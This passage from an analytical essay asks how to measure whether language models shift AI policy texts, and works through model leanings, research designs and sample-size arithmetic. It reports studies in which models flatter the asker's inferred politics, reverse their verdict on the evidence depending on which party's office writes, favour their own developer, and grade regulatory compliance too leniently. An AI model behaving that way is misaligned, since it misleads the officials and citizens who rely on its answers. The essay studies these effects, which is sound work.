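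Both reviews concern the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the gap. But reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who broke the rules may have been busier, less expert or more easily pleased than those who kept them, and might have given the same scores without help. A reviewer could also have settled on a score first and then asked a chatbot to write the justification. If the models did cause the gap, they made reviewers more lenient, but this comparison can't establish that they caused it. It is better evidence that a ban and a name on the document don't stop professionals from having AI do the writing.

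No participant in any of the experiments was drafting official policy. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check and edit a model's text more carefully when misrepresentation would have consequences for them. A ministry's lawyers might also remove a distortion that the drafter had missed. But writers in the main study had written their own paragraph just before they saw the model's, so they could compare the two, whereas an official who starts with a chatbot's draft has no fresh record of their own view to check it against.

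The models are also old for the field. Röttger and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o that was in ChatGPT in mid-2025, and the assistant in Bhat and colleagues' study was based on GPT-3, which is older than ChatGPT. Newer models may be better at following an instruction to preserve the writer's stance. Röttger and colleagues still expect the broad pattern to last, because companies train their models to produce text that people like, and people like text that makes them sound sure of themselves. This is a better argument for amplification than for a pull, since people's preference for confident prose is no reason to expect a model to favour one side of a policy question.

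## Which way language models lean on AI policy

Anyone who claims that chatbots push AI policy in one direction has to name the direction before looking at the texts. Suppose a legislature that drafts with chatbots passes a weak AI law. Someone who suspects AI influence can attribute the law to the interests of the companies that built the chatbots. If the law is strict, they can attribute it to the caution that companies train into their models, or to large developers who want rules that small rivals can't afford. Any of these explanations could be true. But if the hypothesis fits every outcome equally well, each outcome has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the law can't count as evidence for it.

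Chance causes a similar problem even when the researcher is careful. Suppose she scores a collection of texts on five unrelated policy scales and reports AI influence if any of them shows a shift that chance would produce 5% of the time. If chatbots have no effect at all, she will still report AI influence about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). If she names one scale and one direction in advance, the chance of a false report drops to 2.5%.

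### Five directions and one licence

At least five directions are plausible, and a text can move along one without moving along the others.

- Lighter duties on developers: the law requires less of the companies that build models.
- Advantage for one developer: a named company gains on its rivals.
- More authority or standing for AI systems: the law hands decisions to software, or gives the software itself rights or protections.
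- More adoption: government, firms or the public use AI more.
- Stricter safety rules: someone, though not necessarily a developer, has to do more to prevent AI from causing harm.

A government can make AI safety rules stricter and developers' duties lighter at the same time. For example, it could require hospitals to test their AI tools, which adds no duties for developers, and repeal developers' duty to list copyrighted training data, which doesn't affect safety.

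An invented licensing bill shows how much scores in the five directions can differ. Every version of the bill requires a company to get a licence before releasing a large model. Scores run from −2 to +2, and a positive score means movement in the direction named at the top of the column.

| Version of the bill | Lighter duties | Advantage for company X | Authority or standing for AI | Adoption | Stricter safety |
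|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts must test every model | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| The same, but X's current models are exempt | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| The same as the top row, but an AI system decides who gets a licence | −2 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| A fee and no tests, and public offices must use a licensed model | −1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

We can therefore infer little about whose side the chatbot took from its support for licensing. Some of the scores also depend on forecasts. Adoption is scored −1 on the assumption that tests delay new products, but hospitals might buy more AI if they trusted the licence, which would make the score positive.

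The tool in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) rates AI laws and other policy texts on ten attributes, including antitrust, safety and security, industrial policy and labour. It measures how relevant a text is to each attribute, so a bill that abolished safety tests and a bill that introduced them could both rate highly on safety. To show which way a text leans, the ratings would also need to record whether it is for or against each attribute.

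*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between AI systems, includes a workable scale for advocacy of AI welfare, which can be used to score support for the standing of AI systems. A text scores 0 if it takes no concrete position, 1 for abstract remarks about precaution, 2 for an argument that people can wrong an AI system, and 3 for specific protections, such as a right not to be arbitrarily deleted. Supporting such protections needn't come at the expense of safety. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process and a balancing of rights can reconcile AI rights with AI safety.

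### Enthusiasm for AI

The best measurements of pro-AI bias in language models concern careers and investments. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) gave the same three tasks to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

For their first task, Trabelsi and colleagues asked language models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and start-ups, using 100 prompts that never mentioned AI. At least one AI option appeared in 75% of the lists, and when one did, it usually came first, with an average rank of 1.23. AI appeared in nearly every list about study or start-ups, but in only 41% of the lists about investment. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. Many of the prompts asked what was best "right now", and the researchers cite other work in which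 such wording made models recommend AI more often.

In the salary task, the models' estimates could be checked against actual pay. The researchers used US government records to match 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same occupation, state, industry, year and pay level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. In 495 of the matched pairs, the researchers swapped the job titles and changed nothing else. The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid only 2.7% more, which leaves an excess of about 7% (1.102 / 1.027). The swap changed the whole title, so some of the effect may come from words other than "AI", such as a more senior-sounding rank.

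The last task compared AI degree programmes with neighbouring ones, such as computer science and cybersecurity. Models had to estimate how many degrees and other credentials a programme awarded in a year. Their overestimates were about 28% greater for the AI programmes. Because 209 of the 608 yearly records showed no awards, this figure compares 1 plus the prediction with 1 plus the true count, so a guess of two awards where there were none counts as a threefold overestimate. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the figure was 15%. The direction of the difference is fairly secure because all 11 models erred the same way, but its size is less certain.

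Overrating AI is not a position on AI policy. Someone can believe that machine-learning engineers are very highly paid and still want a licence required for every model they build, perhaps because she thinks AI is so important. In the Annenberg survey, though, people who expected good things from AI were much less likely to want more regulation. If models' answers are correlated in the same way, a model that overrates AI would lean towards lighter rules. That can't be assumed, because a company can train a model to be cautious about AI risks without changing its estimates of salaries.

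The results bear more directly on adoption. An official who asks a model which industries a regional development fund should support is asking much the same question as Trabelsi and colleagues asked about investment and start-ups, and the answer will probably put AI near the top. Of the five directions, this one has the most evidence, though the prompts were requests for personal and business advice rather than advice on public policy.

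### Left and right

Many more studies have tested where models stand between left and right. Rozado (2025) used four methods in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. He compared models' wording with phrases that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress, had another model classify their policy recommendations as left, centre or right, measured how warmly they wrote about politicians of each side, and gave them three political quizzes. The chatbots came out left of centre on average by every method. Another study, described in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, asked users to compare answers to 30 political prompts and collected 180,126 judgments.

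Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want more AI regulation, so a left-leaning model might favour stricter rules, whereas people who worry about the industry's influence usually have looser rules in mind. Anomify, a data company, had models choose between opposing statements, 100 times for each prompt, and most preferred regulation to libertarian ideals, according to The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political*. This gives the idea only a little support, because the test was about regulation in general, and a model could favour strict rules for banks and light ones for AI.

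Evidence from real rulemaking is a reason to be wary of this inference. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gave models proposed US regulations, asked how the rules should change, and compared the answers with comments that people had submitted. Most models agreed most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions. Their answers overlapped with up to 68% of the claims made by government bodies, but with as little as 26% of those made by unions. One would not expect this from the kind of model that a quiz places on the left. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a model disagrees with unions, because they may raise details about working conditions that the model leaves out. The regulations also covered many subjects, so the study doesn't show which way models lean on AI policy.

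Quizzes also make models choose between fixed answers, which officials rarely ask for when they want help with a memo. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) argues that abstract quizzes have little to do with legislative reasoning. It gave models real bills from the Romanian Senate, compared their reasoning with the official explanatory memoranda, and concluded that the models' tendency to make things up was a greater risk than any stable ideology. *IssueBench* (2025) stays closer to ordinary use. It combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 requests for writing help taken from real conversations, producing about 2.5 million prompts. It counts a model as biased on an issue only if the model tends to take the same stance across many of these requests, which is close to what a leaning on AI policy would have to mean.

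Leanings also change. Rozado found that even an early version of Grok leaned moderately left. A later Financial Times test, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, put Grok on the centre-right and the GPT models, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also identifies Grok as the only chatbot that had moved noticeably with politics in Washington. The methods differ, so the size of Grok's move is uncertain, but a leaning measured in one year does not reliably predict that of the next year's product.

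### Models that follow the user

A more basic objection is that a model may have no position of its own to measure. It may instead adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe or want, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much of the measured left-lean depends on sycophancy. They asked six models 500 American opinion-survey questions on which the parties differ most, then checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. They then repeated the questions after adding one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

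| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence presenting the asker as conservative was enough to make every model lean right instead of left. A progressive sentence had much less effect, and Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models already assume an anonymous asker is on the left. When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

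This explanation is plausible but not proven. A model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect how it produces its answers. The progressive sentence also had less room to shift the answers, since a share that starts at 77% can rise by only 23 points. The models furthest left at the start moved furthest right, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of accommodation. But there were only six models, and each shift is measured from the model's starting point, which tends to produce such a correlation by itself. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models do lean left when the asker states no politics.

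The consequence for policy texts is easiest to see in the earlier pass-through calculation. Suppose that once a model with leaning m has picked up the drafter's position, z, it gives way by a fraction s of the distance between them. Its advice then sits at m + s × (z − m), and with a pass-through of p her text moves by

p × (1 − s) × (m − z)

If the model is at −20, the drafter is at +10 and the pass-through is 0.1, the text moves 3 points towards the model's position when s is 0, but only 0.6 points when s is 0.8. When s is 1, the model fully adopts the drafter's position, so the text does not move.

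Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes a small test of this on AI regulation. In the prompt, an imaginary policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament needed replies to two emails, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left Social Democrat, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right Christian Democrat. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Esken's office was that the case for strong AI regulation was better supported, with medium confidence. The reply to Merz's office reached the opposite conclusion, also with medium confidence.

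Changing the politician can thus reverse an assessment of the evidence, but the names may not be the only cause. Esken's email raised the concern that big companies would entrench their power without robust rules, while Merz's raised the concern that compliance costs would keep small companies out. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Swapping the names but leaving the concerns in place would show how much the names matter. Marsh stresses that the tests were small and that similar changes elsewhere made no difference.

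If both offices drafted from these replies, each would become more confident that the evidence was on its side, but neither would move towards the other, and they would not shift in the same direction. That would still be influence, and bad for a committee that hopes to be persuaded by evidence, but a search for a shift in the average position would probably miss it.

Sycophancy does not rule out a common direction, however, because the model has to guess what the user wants. If it takes every anonymous official for an academic who wants strict rules, it will give all of them the same slant. Its own leaning also has more room when the user asks for something new. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He dictates his ideas and asks for two or three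 more. The structure may follow his own views closely, but the extra ideas have to come from somewhere else. (His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.)

The Financial Times test is the best evidence that language models have some political leaning of their own. According to Hvylya, the newspaper's journalist John Burn-Murdoch found that the models' political nudges persisted after he accounted for sycophancy. The centre-left models moved most people slightly left but drew people on the far left back towards the centre, as we would expect if a model pulls people towards its own position from both sides.

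Models can also react to the name attached to an argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which models rated fixed texts, including two on US AI policy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans, but 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. A civil-rights argument got nearly the same rating under either name, 0.72 and 0.74. If the model simply favored Republicans, it would have rated both arguments higher under their name. One likely explanation is that it marked down an argument that didn't fit its supposed author. An official who has a chatbot assess submissions on an AI bill could then undervalue a group's submission for departing from the group's usual position, in either direction.

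### The developer's interests

Direct tests are rarer, and the best one measures whether models favour the companies that made them. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 unflattering news stories, using 25 prompts. Other models rated how favourable each answer was. The researchers then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker, after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. A score of 1 would mean that a model always excused its own company and always condemned the others.

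| Company | Favouritism towards itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

xAI's score amounts to a difference of about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. Nobody would notice the smaller difference in a single conversation. Three of the seven companies show no effect, so favouritism isn't inevitable in a chatbot. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the other four intended it, caused it by accident or had nothing to do with it. For each of those four, the newest model tested was the least partial, which may mean that the companies are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising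 a test.

Two of the 25 prompts were about policy: whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more, and how regulators might respond. In one exchange, DeepSeek's V4 Pro model denied that an accusation by OpenAI justified more regulation of DeepSeek, and added that "regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic". Finke and Casper chose that example because it was unusually favourable, and their main estimates pool all 25 prompts, so neither shows how strong the effect is on regulation.

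Even a strong bias in each chatbot toward its own developer would not add up to a push for lighter AI rules. Grok might produce text that excuses xAI and condemns OpenAI, and ChatGPT might do the reverse. Much of this bias would cancel out in a legislature that used several companies' chatbots equally, but not in one that bought licences from a single company. A test for this bias therefore has to name the company.

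### Regulation and rights

Tests that ask models about AI regulation itself are few and small. Umberto Nizza questioned four models about the EU's AI Act. Answers from Llama and ChatGPT raised concerns that the cost of compliance would stifle innovation, especially in smaller companies, while those from Gemini and Claude were more balanced. Interviews with four models about one law can't establish a leaning or show what the same models would write for a user with her own views. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory, with models as the players, so it doesn't directly test what a model would put in a bill.

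A model can also favor developers without giving any opinion, by judging their compliance too generously. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had ten models assess compliance with the AI Act, and some tended to give higher marks than human experts did. A regulator that relied on such a model would enforce the same law less strictly. Some of the leniency may come from missing information, because the experts could consult outside sources and the models couldn't.

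There seems to be no direct test of which policies on AI rights language models favour. The nearest work is about what models say about themselves. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) tests 115 models for denials of consciousness that it attributes to training. A model that denies having feelings may be less likely to argue for AI rights, but it could still recommend that the law let AI agents sign contracts or own property, because that would be convenient for business. It could also recommend that software decide who gets a licence, which would give AI systems authority without implying that they have feelings.

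## Comparing policy positions with and without AI help

A model's leaning doesn't change a law if the people who draft with it ignore that leaning. To learn whether AI changed their positions, a researcher needs to know what they would have written without it. That text rarely exists for real legislation, so she has to use a substitute, such as another office's bill, the same official's earlier work or a previous draft. The comparison is misleading whenever the substitute differs from the missing text for some reason other than AI.

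### Scoring what a text asks for

The researcher first has to turn each text into a position. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) calls the rule for doing this a codebook function. The function reduces a long document to a simple measure, such as its topic or ideological position, so that texts with different wording can be compared. For AI policy, the measure could be a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means no change in AI developers' duties and higher scores mean stricter duties.

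Coders who rate a text by general impression may respond to its tone, so the rules should have them answer questions about its provisions. In *Understanding AI Legislation* (2025), Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility applied yes-or-no questions to 23 AI bills, including whether a bill requires risk assessments or sets up a new institution. A researcher could convert such answers to points, for example by adding ten for a mandatory safety test and subtracting ten if most companies are exempt. Simply counting the yes answers would measure how many topics a bill covers rather than how strict it is, since a new institution may regulate AI companies or promote them.

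Writing good questions takes trial and error. At Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility (2026), a policy team writes them and the whole project staff tests them. Trained evaluators now code bills from Congress and all 50 states for a public database (Brown University, 2026). But a researcher who refines her questions on the texts she plans to compare may settle on the ones where AI-assisted texts happen to score differently. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) describes a safeguard from earlier work, in which researchers build the codebook on one sample and estimate the effect on another.

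Coders shouldn't know which texts had AI help. Deleting the labels isn't enough, because coders may recognise a chatbot's style, or think they do, and let that affect their scores. One person could list each text's provisions in plain words, and a second person could score the lists. The first person may still leave something out, so two people should independently list the provisions of some texts.

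Several coders should also score the same texts, to show how far they agree. The Brown centre had few scorers for its 23 bills and acknowledges that inconsistent scoring could have affected its results. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) had 597 people place tweets by members of Congress between left and right. They split the raters at random into two halves, whose average scores had a correlation of 0.92 for all tweets but only 0.80 for tweets by Democrats. Raters could easily tell the parties apart but had more trouble ranking members of the same party. A shift caused by drafting help would probably be small, like the differences within a party.

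Le Mens and Gallego also had language models score the texts. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks based on experts, paid online workers or senators' votes, and scoring 900 tweets cost $1.50 instead of £1,626. This would make it affordable to score every AI bill in the United States. However, a model could score chatbot prose two points stricter than human prose with the same provisions, and the correlation would hardly change. A researcher would then find a two-point effect of drafting help that doesn't exist. She can check for this by having a chatbot reword some human texts, confirming by hand that no provision has changed, and seeing whether the scores change. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses the model as one member of a panel, which limits the damage from its errors.

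### Assigning the assistant by lottery

Assigning AI access by lottery gives the most trustworthy comparison. Suppose a ministry has 40 drafting teams and randomly picks 20 to get an AI assistant. The researcher has to compare the positions of all 20 teams that got access with those of all 20 that didn't, whether or not they used it. If she drops the teams that ignored the assistant, she reintroduces selection bias, because teams that choose to use it may already hold different positions from teams that don't.

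Including teams that had access to the assistant but didn't use it dilutes the result. If half the teams with access use the assistant and their texts move by 2 points, the average for the whole group moves by 1 point. Dividing that average by the share of teams that used the assistant recovers the 2 points, provided that access changed nothing for the others. Teams without access may also use a chatbot on their phones or copy passages from colleagues who have the assistant, and both make the measured effect too small.

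The result also depends on what the comparison group gets instead. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policy futures. The system isn't a drafting assistant, but it did change policy attitudes. On satellite cybersecurity, the effect was 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading a vignette, a short written scenario, and 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. On science funding, the effects were 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could be due to chance. A ministry would therefore learn most by giving the other 20 teams what they would ordinarily have.

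### The same official before and after

Most offices didn't randomly assign officials to use AI. A researcher can instead compare each official's texts from before and after she began using a chatbot. This removes lasting differences between people, such as party, but not the effects of other changes over time. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT came out and put AI in the news. A researcher studying officials who took up ChatGPT in that period could easily attribute their new support for regulation to the chatbot's drafts, even if it came from the news coverage.

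A study of the petition site Change.org shows that a before-and-after comparison can both succeed and fail on the same data. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, followed 4,611 people who had written more than one petition. For those who gained access to the tool between petitions, the second was about 39% longer than the first. For those who had access both times or neither time, it was 6% or 7% longer. That difference is hard to explain without the tool.

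Among writers who gained access to the AI tool between petitions, the odds of receiving a comment within 30 days were 25% lower for the second petition than for the first. This drop alone is not evidence that the tool made petitions less successful, because the odds fell by 34% among writers who had access both times. Corpus and colleagues attribute the general decline to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Officials' positions could show the same pattern if an office bought an AI assistant just after a year of unusually strict or lenient bills.

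### Offices that adopt at different times

Staggered adoption lets researchers correct for changes over time. If some offices get an AI assistant in January and others in June, the second group's change from January to June shows what would have happened to the first group without it. Subtracting the second group's change from the first group's gives a difference-in-differences estimate.

Corpus and colleagues' main analysis relies on Change.org having launched its tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. In those weeks, access added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and made petitions more alike, but it didn't bring them more signatures or comments. The researchers compared countries by access rather than use, so they didn't need a detector to sort the petitions. They estimate that over half of the petitions written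 with access were AI-generated. The study shows that this design can work on a very large scale outside a laboratory, but its main results concern wording and success. Nobody has scored the petitions about AI to see whether the tool changed what they ask for.

The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Corpus and colleagues checked that Australian petitions had followed the same trends as the others before the launch. Offices that adopt chatbots and offices that don't may be less alike. In Hatz and colleagues' surveys, support for regulation rose by 25 points among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and by 9 points among Democrats, from 75% to 84%. If all the offices that adopted chatbots that year had been Republican and all the others Democratic, the estimated effect would have been +16 points even if no chatbot had influenced anyone.

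Adoption is never that lopsided, but it isn't random either. Liang and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing spread at different rates among regional groups of UN member states, and they suggest infrastructure, language and institutional policy as possible reasons. Each could also affect how a country's position on AI develops. When countries adopt at different times, the researcher also has to avoid comparing late adopters with early ones, whose positions may still be shifting.

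### Matched texts and successive drafts

Where there are no adoption dates, a researcher can pair each AI-assisted bill with an unassisted one on the same subject, from the same year and party and a similar state. Matching can't account for differences she doesn't observe, above all how much the sponsor likes AI. She also needs to know which bills had help, and the detectors that identify AI text make mistakes. If a tenth of the texts in each group belong in the other, she will measure a true difference of 2 points as 1.6. Matching on too many features can also hide an effect of AI help. If chatbots add exemptions to bills, for example, pairing bills with the same number of exemptions removes that difference from the comparison.

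Comparing successive drafts of one text gives a closer estimate of what it would have been without AI help. Suppose an official's notes score 50, the chatbot's draft 58, her edited version 55 and the lawyers' final text 51. The chatbot moved the text by 8 points and people reversed 7 of them, so its lasting influence is probably about 1 point.

In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, each writer recorded an opinion and wrote a paragraph before seeing the model's version, which allowed a comparison of positions with and without AI help. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), an earlier version of their paper, the main results held after they dropped cases where writers reported little knowledge of the issue, little interest in it or little confidence in their view. The results are therefore somewhat more likely to apply to officials,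 who usually know their subject.

Outside an experiment, a text can change between drafts for reasons other than AI help, such as a lobbyist's call or the official's own change of mind. If the official starts by asking a chatbot for a bill, there is no earlier draft to compare. A few lines on what the bill should require, written before the first prompt, would be an easy substitute for that draft.

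### A difference of two points, worked through

This example uses invented numbers to show how the estimate changes with each comparison. Researchers score texts on AI policy and road safety from offices that received an AI assistant and offices that didn't. Higher scores mean stricter rules on both topics.

| Topic | Offices | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | With an assistant | 48 | 56 | +8 |
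| AI policy | Without one | 47 | 53 | +6 |
| Road safety | With an assistant | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Road safety | Without one | 51 | 54 | +3 |

The first row shows that offices with an assistant became 8 points stricter on AI policy. Offices without one also moved 6 points in the same period, perhaps because of a scandal or an election, which leaves a difference of 8 − 6 = +2. The same subtraction for road safety gives 5 − 3 = +2. Subtracting the road safety difference from the AI policy difference leaves zero, so there is no sign of a shift specific to AI policy.

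The zero could arise whether or not the assistant influenced AI policy. The assistant may add a few requirements to every bill, in which case it did make AI policy 2 points stricter. Or the offices that got the assistant may have hired stricter staff, who would account for the 2 points without any influence from it. The comparison with the control topic does count against the idea that the model treats AI as a special case, for instance by protecting its developer, but only if a point means roughly the same on both scales and the model has no particular leaning on road safety.

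### How many texts this takes

Even the +2 means little without enough texts behind it, since chance alone can produce a difference of that size. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of texts needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and δ the shift the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With a standard deviation of 20 and a shift of 2, n is about 1,570.

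A before-and-after comparison of two groups uses four averages instead of two, each with its own random error. It needs about 3,140 texts in each of the four cells, or 12,560 in all. Subtracting a control topic doubles the number per cell again, to about 6,280 in each of eight cells. These figures apply only if the texts are independent. If each office contributes 20 texts and any two texts from the same office have a correlation of 0.1, the comparison needs 2.9 times as many texts.

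AI policy doesn't produce that many texts. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brown centre and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions in Congress and the state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. That is just over half the number of texts needed for the simplest comparison. New York had the most bills of any state, at 176, followed by Massachusetts with 119 and California with 112. If half of New York's bills had AI help and half didn't, a researcher could reliably detect only a shift of about 8 points or more. About 30% of the 1,804 bills focus on setting up task forces, and most of those would score close to 50 with or without AI help.

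A study of one legislature that finds no effect can rule out a large one, since detecting a difference of 8 points takes only about 98 texts per group, but a small effect could go undetected. Researchers could use existing texts to test the claim that chatbots have transformed AI policy.

Comparing each text with its own earlier version reduces the required sample size the most. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.9, about 157 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point difference, because the comparison removes most of the variation between bills. A few ministries that kept their officials' opening notes could collect that many pairs, which is a better use of effort than waiting for thousands of finished laws.

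### What lobbying researchers have tried

Political scientists have long had the same difficulty measuring the influence of lobbyists, who meet officials often but seldom leave proof of what they changed. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) reviews three approaches and points out that a group can succeed without changing a law, if it prevents something worse. A chatbot could likewise persuade an official to drop a clause before it appears in any draft.

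One approach, process-tracing, follows a decision step by step, from what a group wanted, through its contacts with officials, to their response and the final outcome. With few cases, the researcher can check each rival explanation. But much lobbying happens in private, and as Dür puts it, "the absence of proof may be taken as proof of absence". AI use may be easier to trace because a chatbot session, unlike a telephone call, usually leaves a transcript, as in Kingsland. The transcript shows what the chatbot proposed and when, but not whether the official would have thought of it anyway.

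Researchers also ask the people involved who influenced a policy. The answers cover every channel of influence, including ones that leave no documents, but they measure perceptions rather than actual influence. On European trade policy, for example, campaign groups complained that business had much more influence than they did, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Officials also have reasons to deny outside influence. The method seems even weaker for AI, because participants in the writing experiments often didn't notice that a model had changed their views. It may work better for narrow questions, such as who first suggested a particular fine.

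Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group wanted. Dür describes a study of 15 European proposals in which Schneider and Baltz measured a group's influence on a national ministry as

influence = |g − first| − |g − final|

where g is the group's ideal position, "first" the ministry's initial position and "final" the national position at the end. The vertical bars mean that only the distance counts, whichever side it is on. To apply this to a chatbot, suppose its leaning is 30, an office's first draft scores 50 and the final text 44. The distance falls from 20 to 14, so the text has moved 6 points towards the model, or 0.3 of the original gap. If the chatbot caused the whole movement, 0.3 is the pass-through.

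The method usually fails to meet that condition, because a new minister or an industry campaign may have moved the text in the same direction. Dür concludes that preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process-tracing to underestimate it, and he recommends combining them. An AI model's ideal position is also less stable than a trade association's. An association may misstate what it wants for tactical reasons, but it doesn't usually change its aim to suit whoever is asking, whereas some models' answers shift toward the user's views. A researcher would therefore have to measure the model's leaning with the officials' own prompts.

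Together, the methods could still make a convincing case for influence. If texts from many offices moved towards a model's leaning, and the relevant clauses first appeared in the model's answers in chat logs, any other explanation would have to account for both findings. A shift with no trace in the logs would suggest another cause, or influence that reached officials by another route.

### What shared text with model bills shows

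A model bill is a template, often written by a company or campaign group, that legislators can adapt. Model bills are a useful precedent because outside text enters the law through them much as it does through a chatbot. Pham and colleagues searched their 1,804 bills for sentences from three templates: one reportedly written by the software company Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group.

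The comparison used sentences of at least ten words and scored each pair by how many characters must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of a template's sentences had a match of 80% or more. Twelve bills passed this test for the Lawyers' Committee template, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's, so at most 25 of the 1,804 bills closely followed any of the three.

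Ten long sentences rarely match by accident, so these results establish a connection between the texts. For one bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, the Lawyers' Committee clearly supplied most of the wording. The bill follows the group's template almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its part on data security. The template had been public for about nine months, and the group endorsed the bill. This does not show that the group changed the sponsor's position, since a senator who already wanted such a law would naturally choose a template that matched his views.

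In other cases, it is unclear who borrowed from whom. The Workday template became public in March 2024, but three of the nine similar bills date from 2023. Workday may have shown legislators the text privately, or, as Pham and colleagues point out, the bills may have influenced the template. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, and four of the twelve bills similar to it are also from that year. Unless all four were introduced in the last weeks of the year or revised later, some probably preceded the template or drew on an older source that the template also used.

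Reporting can answer some questions that text matching leaves open. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* quotes James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, who said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. His bill falls below Pham and colleagues' threshold, so their method misses a documented contact. Workday said it hadn't lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, where legislators introduced four of the nine similar bills. If that is true, the text must have reached those states some other way, perhaps through other legislators. A Washington representative told The Record that he had worked on his bill with Workday and other companies and had also talked to a California legislator with a similar one.

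The amount of shared text is also a poor guide to its importance. The Record found one line from Workday's template, with slight changes, in at least six states' bills. The line limits the rules to software built or adapted to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. Critics said employers could escape the law by claiming that a person made the final choice. A bill that copied only this line would be nine sentences short of the threshold. Conversely, changing "shall" to "may" in "A developer shall report each serious incident to the office within 72 hours" makes reporting optional, but the two versions still match at well over 80%. Comparing provisions avoids this problem. The framework from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility takes the number of questions answered yes for both a bill and a template, and divides it by the number answered yes for at least one of them.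 If a bill has 12 yes answers, a template has 10 and they share 8, the overlap is 8 out of 14, or 57%.

Chatbots will make text matching harder to interpret. A legislator who asks one for an AI hiring bill may get sentences from a published template without knowing the template exists, so a match no longer implies contact with the group that wrote it. A lobbyist can also have a chatbot reword a template until no sentence matches. In both cases, the provisions and the record of who asked for them are better evidence than the wording.

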